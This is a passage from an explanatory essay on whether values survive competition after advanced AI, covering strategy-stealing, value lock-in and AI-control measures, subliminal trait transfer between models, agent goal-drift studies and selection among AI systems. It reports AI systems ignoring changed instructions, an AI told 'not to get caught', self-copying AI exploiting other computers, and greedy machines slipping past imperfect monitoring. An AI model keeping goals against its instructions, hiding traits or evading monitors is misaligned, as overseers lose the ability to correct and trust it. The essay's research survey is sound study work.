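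Both sides could also expand faster by wasting resources. They might take apart whole solar systems to build rockets that had a 1 in 10 trillion chance of catching up with the frontier. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to do some of this early on, while a little extra speed could still win them many new systems. As unclaimed space ran out, they would cut back, and they would have no reason to use up the last systems they reached.

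One commenter agreed that this would work for a civilisation that started with a large part of the frontier, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another answered that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find a patient person. A third doubted that anyone would pay to send happiness to places they would never see. This may be less of a problem than it sounds, because launching the first probes would take an enormous public effort, and few people would make sacrifices for a project whose only purpose was to spread.

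Shulman's numbers are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If the instruction slowed the probes a thousand times more than he thought, the Eudaimonians would still be only ten light years behind at the end. The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that they can wait, because humans who want happy lives mostly want some of them now.

### Christiano's assumption

The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, since an extra mark on the board is never a disadvantage. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method.

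In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano applied the idea to rivalry between people and AI systems with unintended goals. He assumed that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, as they can with money.

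The researcher Jessica Taylor bases an argument from symmetry on this assumption. Suppose AI systems with unwanted goals control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people can be divided into 99 groups that each control 1%. If every group can compete as well as the AI systems do, all hundred factions should expect to end up with equal shares, so people should expect to keep 99%.

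The claim that any patient actor can copy the winning strategy is plausible as an approximation, because the resources and abilities that bring influence are useful for almost any purpose. If an AI system can get rich by designing better batteries, a hospital charity with an equally good AI system can do the same.

One difficulty is that people also spend money on themselves, but Christiano thinks this reduces their influence only once. For example, one heiress might invest her entire $100 million for the distant future, while another with the same fortune spends $30 million on her own life and puts the other $70 million into the same investments. Both fortunes then grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays at 100 to 70.

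This works only if nobody withdraws from the $70 million. If the second heiress's descendants withdraw an extra 1% every year, then after 500 years their fund will hold less than $500,000 for every $100 million in the other. Ordinary families tend to make such withdrawals, so Christiano may be too optimistic in calling the loss "one-time".

His essay also discusses ways the assumption could fail. First, people may not manage to build AI systems that pursue the goals they intend, which would leave them without an equally capable agent of their own to copy the strategy. In the discussion below the essay, he added that people might hand resources to a badly understood AI system because it seemed like a good idea at the time, or might know how to align their systems and not bother. In each case, the resources would end up serving goals that nobody had chosen.

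Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected that a person may be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for him to understand, and that an AI system that goes along with its owner's mistakes will do worse than a rival with no owner. Christiano replied that the owner wouldn't have to choose the strategy. He could ask the system to make him money and keep him in control of it, without telling it to start a car company. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano assumed narrow wishes when arguing that his systems would be safe, and broad ones when arguing that they could compete.

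Wei Dai also thought the word "assumption" was misleading, since much of the work is trying to make the assumption true. If people develop AI systems that serve their owners well, many different values can compete on equal terms. Otherwise, those values may lose whatever their merits. Christiano agreed that this research goal could use a better name.

### A theorem about who keeps their wealth

Economists have studied a simpler version of this question, whether markets gradually remove traders with false beliefs. The answer is also relevant to traders with unusual tastes.

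In a complete market, people can trade claims on every possible future event, such as a payment due only if next year's harvest fails. If nobody cheats or steals, this trade leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome, in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. The main result, which Blume and Easley (2006) proved in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, is that in any Pareto-optimal outcome, only people's patience and the accuracy of their beliefs determine who survives in the long run. Traders who don't survive end up consuming next to nothing.

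In the simplest case, the odds are the same every year and each trader's beliefs are fixed. Each trader then has a survival index:

survival index = ln β − D

Here β is the discount factor, the value a trader puts on consumption next year relative to this year. D measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. If p is the true probability of each event and q is the trader's estimate, D is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all events, which is zero when the estimates are exactly right. Any trader whose index is lower than another trader's eventually vanishes.

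Suppose half of all harvests fail. A monastery values next year's bread at 99% of this year's, but believes that 60% of harvests fail. A merchant family values next year's bread at 98% and knows the true odds. The monastery's index is about −0.030 and the family's is about −0.020, so the monastery loses its wealth to the merchants even though it is more patient. If the monks had believed that 55% of harvests fail, their index would have been about −0.015, and the merchants would have lost their wealth to the monastery.

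Attitudes to risk affect how quickly a trader runs out of bread, but not which trader does. People trade until they agree on the relative price of bread in each possible future. The value a trader puts on a loaf in a given future year depends on how patient they are, how likely they think that future is, and how badly they want another loaf. Differences in patience and accuracy compound every year, so traders can keep agreeing on prices only if the one with the lower index wants another loaf more and more badly. That happens only as that trader's own supply runs out.

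The formula also has no term for what people spend their resources on, such as missions or paintings. Whether the monks spend their bread on the poor or on a golden altar makes no difference to their survival if they are equally patient about both. This is close to what Christiano assumes. But patience partly depends on what someone values. In this model, a movement that plans for a thousand years has an advantage over parents who care mainly about their grandchildren.

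The same formula makes false certainty a severe handicap. Someone who gives a failed harvest no chance will agree to hand over everything he owns if the harvest fails, and he is ruined the first time it does. Blume and Easley found that, all else equal, people who learn from evidence and gave the truth some chance at the start have an advantage in markets. Among these learners, those with fewer possibilities to sort through do better.

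Several conditions limit how far this result applies to the AI transition. In a later paper, Blume and Easley showed that the earlier conditions are necessary for survival but not sufficient. The theorem also fails in incomplete markets, where people can't insure against everything. Tastes can then affect survival, and impatient traders with false beliefs sometimes last. For example, a family that can't insure its harvest may outlast better-informed neighbours because it worries too much and so fills its barn. After the transition, some of the largest risks would be uninsurable, since no insurer can pay out after a war that destroys it.

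The theorem also assumes that total output stays within fixed limits, which isn't true of a civilisation spreading through space. In a growing economy, people whose wants are easily satisfied end up with a shrinking share of the wealth. Suppose the value of an extra dollar to a collector is inversely proportional to her consumption, while for her more contented neighbour it is inversely proportional to the cube of her consumption. If they are equally patient and equally well informed, then each time the neighbour's consumption doubles, the collector's grows eightfold. The neighbour is never poor, and she may not mind that her share is shrinking. But almost everything in the universe would eventually belong to people whose wants had no limit, and some of those wants could be terrible.

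### Races that everyone would like to stop

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk in San Francisco in July 2025 about whether good values can survive competition. He began by distinguishing the people who do the work from the values the work serves. Parents who hire a guard for their children don't need to be strong themselves. Similarly, if capable AI systems worked on people's behalf, human values could do well even if human workers became hopelessly uncompetitive.

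He then separated two problems that he thinks Scott Alexander conflates in his essay on Moloch. In the first, competition makes everyone worse off than they could have been. In the second, good values put their holders at a disadvantage even when competition wastes nothing. Coordination can solve the first problem because all the competitors want it solved.

Carlsmith's example of the first is "Burning the Cosmic Commons", Robin Hanson's name for a race in which settlers burn much of what they find to reach the next place sooner. Suppose two civilisations can reach 100 star systems between them. If both travel at a moderate speed, each gets 50. If one burns 10 of its systems as fuel to go faster, it reaches 80 and has 70 left, while the other gets 20. If both do this, each reaches 50 and has 40 left. Even if one civilisation wants happy people and the other wants paper clips, each would gain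 10 systems from a treaty they could enforce.

The Locusts gain nothing from that treaty, because it offers them 50 systems later and they already consume 50 in the race, 10 on the way and 40 afterwards. Without the treaty, the Eudaimonians can match them and keep 40 systems, or refuse and keep 20. The more fuel the race requires, the less the Eudaimonians keep by matching. If staying level meant burning 49 of every 50 systems, they could copy the Locusts perfectly and have only one in 50 left to live in.

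### Where copying fails

Locust-like values are therefore Carlsmith's clearest exception to the strategy-stealing assumption, but they may be rare. He admits that it is a little unfair to search all possible values for the one that beats yours, and real competition may never produce such values. But people often come to love things they first wanted only as means. After thirty years, the woman saving for her cottage may prefer the savings to the cottage. Competition rewards this kind of change, so it could make values more locust-like even if nobody sets out to build a Locust.

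A world of Locusts might not be completely without value. Locusts would have to build spaceships and outthink one another, and Carlsmith considers it an open question whether any mind that can do this is also conscious. He still thinks such a future could plausibly be very bad.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Locusts would probably gain much less than Carlsmith fears. He puts the chance that space is mostly defence dominant at perhaps 80%. Everything in space is far away and hard to reach in time, so whoever settles a system first might hold it with a small part of its resources. On this view, ignoring the Locusts altogether would lose about 20% of the future's expected value.

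The 80% is a personal guess, and a fifth of the future is a lot to lose. Defence that takes few resources also helps only those who already hold something. It would stop the Locusts from taking a settled system, but they could still burn fuel to reach an empty one first.

Moral constraints are a more familiar obstacle to copying. A shipping family that refuses to carry slaves can't copy its slave-trading rivals, even though it knows exactly how they make their money. Carlsmith adds that the most competitive strategy might involve suffering or tyranny, so an actor that copied it would do the harm it wanted to prevent. Like Dafoe, he doubts that the recent success of liberal countries is a good guide, since it covers about a century and only a few of the political systems that could exist.

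Constraints don't always favour the worse side, however. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that bad actors might also refuse to do some things. For example, a sect that won't employ unbelievers or charge interest gives up two useful strategies. Honest actors also gain partners, as Beren Millidge argued, which helps them at least while partners matter. We can't say in general whether good actors are held back more by their scruples than bad actors are by their taboos.

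Some actors have to protect vulnerable people, unlike a rival that cares only about paper clips. The burden of keeping those people alive would be heaviest during the transition and would hardly matter later. Ten billion people using ten kilowatts each would need 10^14 watts, which is five times the world's present power use but less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. But human bodies would remain easy to hurt however rich a civilisation became, and a rival could threaten them to extract concessions.

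Preventing value drift also takes time and effort. An actor that doesn't care what its successors want can skip the checking and build them faster. Shulman thought copying values accurately would take very few resources, because computers can compare copies and correct errors. But designing a more capable successor that keeps the same values may be much harder. Even if the careless actor wins, its values may not last, because its successors may not share them.

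Persuasion could be harder to copy. A tolerant party can match a hateful party's advertising budget and hire the same consultants, but it can't copy the hateful party's message without becoming hateful. If people adopt some values more readily than others, actors with equal money and skill will win different numbers of converts. Neither Shulman's probes nor the economists' traders change anyone's mind, so we can't use those results to estimate the size of this effect.

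Carlsmith's last case is recklessness. Actors that don't stop to think may move faster, even if they make mistakes they themselves would regret. This could matter far more than the weight of Shulman's instruction.

Rivals on Earth would all start from the same place, unlike Shulman's civilisations, so at equal speeds whoever launches first would arrive first almost everywhere. An actor that spent a year deciding what to do with the stars would be a light year behind, about a hundred times the lag that Shulman's instruction would cause.

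Greenblatt shared the concern that a race to launch probes could penalise anyone who wanted to reflect first. He also mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. If someone with very few resources could trigger it, equal shares of influence would protect nobody, and every part of the settled universe would need policing.

Carlsmith concludes that coordination could prevent much of the waste, but that the best futures would probably also require someone to stop locust-like actors from arising or growing strong. This frightens him, because a power able to do so could also crush everything else new. He also doubts that strategies have a single ranking by competitiveness, since one may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. In that case there would be no final winner to copy, and competition would not settle on one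 set of values.

### Fanatics can copy too

If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, both good and bad values can survive competition. A movement that wants its enemies to suffer forever could invest patiently, hire honest forecasters and buy the same AI systems as everyone else, then build prisons for those enemies once the competition was over. If it controlled 2% of the world's resources at the start, it would still control about 2% at the end.

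A programme that halved the movement's starting share would then also halve its final share. Copying is therefore the best case for the reformer, because the effect of his work would last and wouldn't depend on reaching a tipping point. The sceptic would do better to argue that a few AI companies and governments will hold the starting shares, and that the party activists in the reformer's programme don't run any of them.

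## How faithfully AI systems could carry values forward

A movement that starts with 2% of the world's resources will still have 2% at the end only if the AI systems working for it keep pursuing its original goals. Anyone who plans to compete now and enjoy the proceeds later depends on this too. Human heirs don't reliably keep their ancestors' values. The baker's grandchildren, for example, still closed the shop on Sundays, but they did it for the football. AI systems might preserve values more reliably, because people can copy software exactly.

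### The case for near-perfect inheritance

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could make it possible to preserve a set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. The report focuses on whether such preservation would be feasible and says little about whether anyone would want it.

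The trustees still paying for horse troughs have a deed that records what the founder wanted, but they can't ask her what she would want now. An AI system that had talked with her at length about her reasons might tell them that she cared about thirsty animals and would now pay for a vet. If scientists learned to emulate brains, the trust could keep a copy of her whole mind and consult it.

Keeping such a record intact is the easy part. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has a 1% chance of damage before the next inspection, and inspectors accept the value that most copies show. The chance of an error is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 80 million with nine. After each inspection, the inspectors repair the bad copies. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them on different continents, and eventually on different planets.

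Error correction only protects stored data. An AI system that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change its values. People seem to hold their values as a mix of habits and intuitions, which new experiences can shift. If AI systems are similar, error correction would preserve the changed values.

Forethought therefore describes an institution that doesn't rely on any single AI system staying loyal. When a hard question came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original interpreter, so that it had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needed to know. Several copies could be given the facts in different orders. If their verdicts differed, the order was improperly affecting the answer. The institution would often reset systems doing routine work to a tested state. Systems that had to learn for years would need supervisors that had learned less to approve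 their output.

The institution could also test its AI systems in simulated crises and try to read their internal computations. As a last resort, it could ban any idea that made them doubt the original values, or stop philosophy and technology altogether. Either measure would preserve the founder's mistakes as well as her wishes. Forethought also acknowledges that constantly resetting AI systems could be a serious wrong if they are beings we can harm.

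Past regimes lacked these tools. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years because it lost a war, and many other governments fell because their own soldiers turned against them or stood aside. A regime whose soldiers were loyal AI systems wouldn't have to fear a mutiny. Longer lives for rulers would do much less to keep regimes in power. Forethought cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years without ageing.

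### What the argument assumes

Forethought is most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could last that long by refusing to change. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life within one or two billion years, so an institution that lasted longer would have to move into space. Leaving aliens aside, Forethought thinks it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. It considers its claims about storage solid, but is less sure that designers could rule out every source of drift.

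It allows three exceptions. An alien civilisation might be stronger, though first contact is probably billions of years away. Usable energy will eventually run out. And some physical event might disrupt the entire universe, although standard cosmology doesn't predict one.

The argument also depends on somebody solving the alignment problem, at least in an easier form. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and its values would only have to be close to those of its makers. It also wouldn't have to keep up with less carefully built AI, because in the report's main case the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance. The institution could ban its rivals' systems and take as long as it liked to check its own.

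This matters to the two colleagues at the foundation because the sceptic's first premise is that competition continues, and here it has already stopped. Forethought mentions that values might also stabilise without much effort if people stopped ageing, all the major technologies had been invented, aligning AI systems took few resources, and those systems were equally good at gaining resources whatever their final values. The last condition is close to the strategy-stealing assumption.

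Values are likely to become permanently fixed eventually if there is even a small, constant chance of it each year. At 0.1% a year, the chance that this happens within a thousand years is about 63%. But the yearly chance could fall towards zero if, for example, civilisation spread so widely that no institution could govern all of it.

### Why selection may favour some carelessness

The sceptic can accept that an institution without rivals could preserve its values and still doubt that competitors could afford to. People who discuss the question tend to imagine one of three futures:

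- A single AI system improves itself until nobody can challenge it, and fixes its goal along the way.
- Many AI systems improve together, and each designs successors that share its values exactly, so the starting mix of values lasts.
- Many AI systems improve together but can't copy their values perfectly, so later values depend partly on the starting mix, partly on chance and partly on competition.

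The sceptic's argument depends on the last of these. She might first say that AI systems that love work will outcompete those that love pleasure. The reply, familiar from Shulman's Eudaimonians, is that a patient pleasure-lover can work now and enjoy itself later. She can answer that somebody must still love pleasure when the time comes, so a pleasure-lover has to check that each successor does, which takes time and effort. An actor that is content for any of its successors to hold power, whatever they value, can skip much of the checking, adopt new designs sooner and send out copies more freely.

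Total carelessness doesn't win either. We can see the trade-off by multiplying growth by the share of successors that keep their maker's values, as in the copying-error formula. The figures here are invented:

| Checking | Growth per generation | Successors that keep the values | Change in resources held by those that keep them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 70% | falls by 23% |
| Moderate | 8% | 99% | rises by about 7% |
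| Exhaustive | 3% | 100% | rises by 3% |

Moderate checking works best, but it still lets 1% of successors depart from the inherited values in each generation. After a hundred generations, any one line of descent has only a 37% chance of never having departed from them. These departures introduce new values, giving selection the variation that the sceptic's third premise requires.

There is some historical evidence that a society can spread its culture and be powerful without strict control over its people. Britain lost its American colonies, but they spread its language and much of its law further than more obedient colonies might have. Today's most powerful countries are also not the ones that control their citizens' opinions most strictly. This is weak evidence about AI, though, because those countries had many other advantages, and rulers have never been able to reset a citizen the way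 a developer can reset an AI system.

Much depends on whether actors must do the hard work of checking successor systems once or in every generation. A capable AI system might work out how to align its successors, write its goal down clearly, and then check each new design with almost no effort. A careful actor would then fall behind its rivals once and keep pace with them afterwards. But every new kind of mind might need a new method. A neural network may understand no better than its human makers how its parameters produce its goals, and the successors it has to check keep getting more capable.

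The size of the careless actors' advantage also matters. By the earlier arithmetic for proportional growth, a 2% advantage would change their share only a little, while a 15% advantage would change it enormously. Nobody has a serious estimate of its actual size, and commercial and military pressure on developers could increase it by rewarding whoever releases a new system first.

If keeping its values fixed makes an AI system much less competitive, selection would work against single-minded optimisers. A system whose only goal is to make paper clips would have to keep exactly that goal through redesigns that might add up to as much change as the whole history of life, while competing with equally capable systems whose goals could change. This makes a universe of paper clips less likely. But a system that gathers resources for people and is committed to handing them over later would have the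 same handicap, so Christiano's hope that such systems could compete on equal terms would also fail.

The starting point could still matter in this world. Competitors mostly have to cope with one another, so different starting populations can settle into different stable patterns, as the traders in the port settled on one language. Animals have competed fiercely for hundreds of millions of years and still carry genes and habits from distant ancestors. So even if the sceptic is right about imperfect copying, she could be wrong that the starting point leaves no trace.

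A reformer can't choose which of today's values will survive. If AI systems copy values imperfectly, he would do better to help create systems that people would be glad to see flourish on their own terms than to rely on systems that must always stay loyal. Parents similarly can't foresee every choice their children will face, but they can try to raise decent people.

### Traits that travel in lists of numbers

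AI developers already train new models on text that older models wrote. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that such text can pass on a trait it never mentions, an effect known as subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, asked it to continue lists of random numbers, and threw away every answer that contained anything except numbers. Then they trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same original model, on the remaining answers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the cat.

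The effect was strong and consistent in OpenAI's models but patchy in models that outsiders can download and study. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small add-on. They found that the trait transferred best when the add-on was of intermediate size, and did not transfer when they trained the whole model.

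The trait also depended heavily on context. Nief and colleagues trained some students on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, with a standing instruction that called the students ChatGPT. Under the same instruction, up to 98% of the students' answers about animals mentioned wolves. When the instruction called them Qwen instead, about 1% did. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour dependably.

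Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They adjusted the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model, separately for each size of add-on, and found that students with the smallest add-ons picked up the trait best. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, these students named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for fully trained students.

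They also tried penalties that hold a student close to the original model, but these strengthened the stray preference rather than blocking it. More varied data strengthened it too, and with enough data even full training passed it on. So the effect doesn't seem to be specific to one method. The 87% is a best case, though, because Feng and colleagues report each set-up at the learning rate that gave the strongest effect.

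According to *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), preferences also pass between models that handle both images and text. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites reports of misalignment passing from teacher to student in this way, which is more worrying than the transfer of a harmless preference such as liking cats.

These experiments make it less clear that AI systems would carry values forward reliably. The student inherits a trait that its designers never chose to pass on, so they would see it as drift. A supervisor who read all the training data would find only numbers. Testing the student works better, but the students that had learned to prefer wolves would not have revealed it in a test that called them Qwen. Feng and colleagues add that some students name no animal when asked for a favourite, yet keep mentioning one in answers to everyday questions.

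We can't turn these results into an error rate for later systems. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model, and usually weak otherwise. A liking for cats from a one-sentence instruction is also very different from a final value that an AI system would protect. And these experiments follow a trait from one teacher to one student, so they don't show whether it would fade or grow over a hundred generations.

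### Whether agents keep the goals they are given

A single AI system can also drift from a value while it works. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund and had an instruction, for example to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received emails and news that pressured it to depart from that instruction, such as complaints from a pension fund about poor returns. The researchers scored goal drift from 0 (none) to 1 and ran each test 20 times.

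All four models drifted to some extent. With a plainly worded instruction, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A firmer instruction to ignore everything except the goal reduced drift a lot.

In a harder version, the agent had to make money first, as a means to cutting emissions, and then switch back to that goal. The longer it spent making money, the worse it was at switching back. GPT-4o mini drifted badly after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. Agents failed to sell their polluting shares more often than they bought new ones.

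Arike and colleagues found signs that the agents may have drifted because they carried on with whatever they had already been doing, rather than because they came to value money for its own sake, like the woman who comes to love her savings more than the cottage. When the researchers replaced the money-making period with meaningless text of the same length, most agents drifted much less. When they replaced an agent's own past replies with nonsense, it drifted more as the nonsense accumulated. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so the researchers treat it as suggestive.

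Newer models do better, but some still continue the drift of an agent they take over from. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) put several models from 2025 in charge of the same fund, and all of them kept to the goal for 30 steps with only minor lapses. The study then gave them the record of an older, weaker agent that had drifted, and let them take over for ten steps. Several models went on drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. In a simulated emergency room most models recovered, so the effect varies with the task.

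Persistence can also be a fault, because an AI system may keep pursuing a goal after being told to change it. When Menon and colleagues changed the instruction from profit to emissions halfway through, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

Both studies tested goals given in an instruction, not values that developers had trained into the model. Arike and colleagues noticed that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, which developers do train for. Some of the measured drift may therefore be models following their trained values over an instruction. In the emergency room scenario, for example, a model told to put insured patients first may have given in to pressure to treat the sickest first because it kept its trained values.

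The tests were also short and offered a simple choice between two goals, and developers have since released much stronger models. None of the agents had to design a successor, the step where the sceptic expects trouble. The results give some support to resets, since the newer models did well with a clean record and often did badly when given a weaker agent's record. But a reset also erases whatever the agent has learned from its work, while a rival that kept its records could still use what it had learned.

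## How customers, armies and rivals select among AI systems today

If an AI system that keeps its records serves customers better than one that its developer keeps resetting, customers will buy it, and its developer will have more money to train a successor. This kind of selection already happens when developers choose which models to train further, customers choose which to buy, companies and armies choose which to trust with real work, and rivals choose which to imitate.

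Suppose a hospital tries two systems for booking appointments. When a request is unclear, one asks a nurse and the other guesses. The system that guesses handles more calls, so the hospital buys it. Its developer then builds the next version on it, and a competitor makes its own system ask fewer questions, even though nobody wanted a careless system. If the guesses had sent patients to the wrong clinic, competition would have favored caution, because the hospital would have bought the system that asks.

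### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) expects competition to reward bad traits more often than good ones. He starts from three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three at least loosely. Companies build different systems, even a model trained from scratch reuses designs and data that worked before, and customers prefer some systems to others.

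Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an individual's own kind at the expense of others. Such behaviour doesn't require selfish thoughts. For example, a cuckoo that leaves its eggs in another bird's nest has more time to feed and lay, whether or not it intends to exploit that bird.

Hendrycks gives the example of two delivery companies that let AI systems plan their routes. The first system is instructed never to break the law, and the second is instructed not to get caught. The second system can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things that the first can't. On most days they perform equally well, but over the years the company with the second system earns a little more and buys more vans. Hendrycks also expects people to check AI decisions less and less, because after a year without mistakes, paying a manager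 to read every decision looks like a waste of money. A new generation of AI might take minutes, so selection could act much faster on AI than it does on animals.

He calls this scenario speculative, and it works only if law enforcement is weak. If the police catch the sly system often enough, the lawful company wins. The two systems also have the same goal and differ only in a constraint, like the shipping family that refused to carry slaves and its rivals. So the example shows how competition could remove scruples, but not how it would change final values.

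### What a breeder can see

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet the three conditions. But they argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that selfishness comes from blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Dog breeders chose which dogs reproduced and often killed those that attacked people, so many breeds became meek and obedient. AI systems are domesticated in this sense too, since people decide which models to develop and release.

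Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated animals and AI systems aren't necessarily safe. People breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. But the danger would then come from what the army wants, which depends partly on political culture.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels found the comparison with dogs too reassuring. In a paper that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they objected that AI developers select for intelligence, which affects whether people stay in control, unlike the traits that dog breeders chose, such as fur colour. They added that anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published it, so no single developer controls the selection.

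Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. He also notes that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan, and thinks buyers with different tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will turn out selfish. Developers retrain models that deceive people, so he thinks deception lowers a model's chances of survival. He expects some AI systems to escape human control and reproduce by themselves one day, but he compares the likely result to the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has never led to catastrophe.

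*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that people judge a complex AI system mainly by its behaviour, so they can miss a failure that is catastrophic but rare. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

*Instrumental succession* argues that the evidence that AI systems want to preserve themselves is weaker than reports of such behaviour suggest, because most of it comes from imitating humans in the training data. This explanation matters more for what the systems value than for whether people can select against the behaviour, since a system that imitates a liar can still mislead the people testing it.

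Boudry and Friederich are right that customers select AI systems deliberately, but customers, like breeders, can select only for what they can observe. An AI system's behaviour can be harder to observe than whether a sheepdog bites. For example, a hospital may never find out how its booking system would behave in an emergency that hasn't happened yet. The two sides of the debate now argue mostly from analogies. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for regulators to have measurable thresholds for when an AI system can evolve enough to need special controls.

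### Machines that build machines

The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes turned the question of what buyers can see into a model. In the economy that Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, describe, firms use machines to make goods for people and also to make more machines. The supply of electricity is fixed. If H machines share E units of electricity and produce F(H, E) units of output, then

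goods for people = F(H, E) − H

because H units of output must go into replacing the machines, which last for one round.

As an illustration, suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and a machine that receives e units produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output.

| Machines | Output of each | Total output | Used to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
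| 200 | 1.33 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines. With 300, there is so little electricity for each machine that it can only replace itself.

In the model, people decide how much electricity a machine gets, but its software determines how the output is divided. A machine of type h makes h copies of itself before it makes anything for people. The best type for people has h = 1, since it replaces itself and uses the rest of its output to make goods for them. If a copying error produces a machine with h = 1.01 and buyers can't tell the two types apart, they pay the same price for both and give both the same electricity. The h = 1.01 line then grows by 1% a round and doubles in about 70 rounds. The only stable outcome is that machines make only more machines and people get nothing.

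If buyers can read the software perfectly, the price of greedy machines can fall to zero, and then no firm will pay for the electricity to make more of them. Ely and Szentes prove only that such prices are possible. If all machines sold at the same price, the greedy ones would spread even though everyone could recognise them.

Their main result concerns buyers who see a machine's record with some error. The record shows how many copies its parent made, plus or minus at most a. Suppose buyers scrap every copy whose record looks wrong. A greedy line then changes each round by a factor of

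h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(1 + a − h) is the chance that the record still looks normal. For example, let the errors reach 0.1 in either direction, with large ones steadily rarer than small ones. A machine that makes 5% too many copies looks suspicious 12.5% of the time, so its line shrinks by about 8% a round. A machine that makes only 1% too many looks suspicious just 0.5% of the time, so its line grows by about 0.5% a round. Blatant greed dies out, but slight greed spreads.

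Ely and Szentes conclude that even with extremely accurate monitoring, the only possible outcome is that people get nothing. More accurate monitoring does slow the process. In the example, a greedy line can double in about 140 rounds, but if monitoring were ten times as accurate, the fastest-growing greedy line would need about 14,000. The result depends on large errors being rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine with 1% too many copies would look suspicious 5% of the time, and its line would shrink.

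The greedy machines in the model have locust-like values, which give the sceptic an example of a final value that spreads because of its content. But the model has no regulator, and nobody in it can edit a machine's software, whereas real developers can retrain an AI system they distrust. The model strongly supports the claim that prices alone may not protect people from systems they only partly understand, but it can't show how often self-promoting software appears or how quickly it would spread in a real economy.

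### Small societies of AI agents

Researchers can also run experiments in which AI agents compete. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) describe an early one in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents, each a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, played a game in which one gave away part of its resources and its partner received twice that amount. They never met the same partner again, but they could see how generously a partner had recently treated others. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This was repeated for ten generations.

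Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, societies of GPT-4o agents became less generous, and societies of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little. When agents could give up some of their own resources to punish a partner, the Claude agents did better, though they hardly ever punished anyone. The Gemini agents punished partners in 14% of encounters and became poorer. All these models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

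The differences between runs of the same model matter more here. Three of the five Claude societies became cooperative. The first generation in those three gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a tipping point, as with the honest traders. Five runs are too few to establish one, but the pattern contradicts the sceptic's premise that the starting point doesn't matter.

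It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Much of the change may belong to the transmission term of the Price equation, because each model rewrote the advice according to its existing tendencies.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a market for answers to hard arithmetic questions. The agents differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it with a reworded version of a successful agent's instructions. No agent knew the rules of the market or received any feedback.

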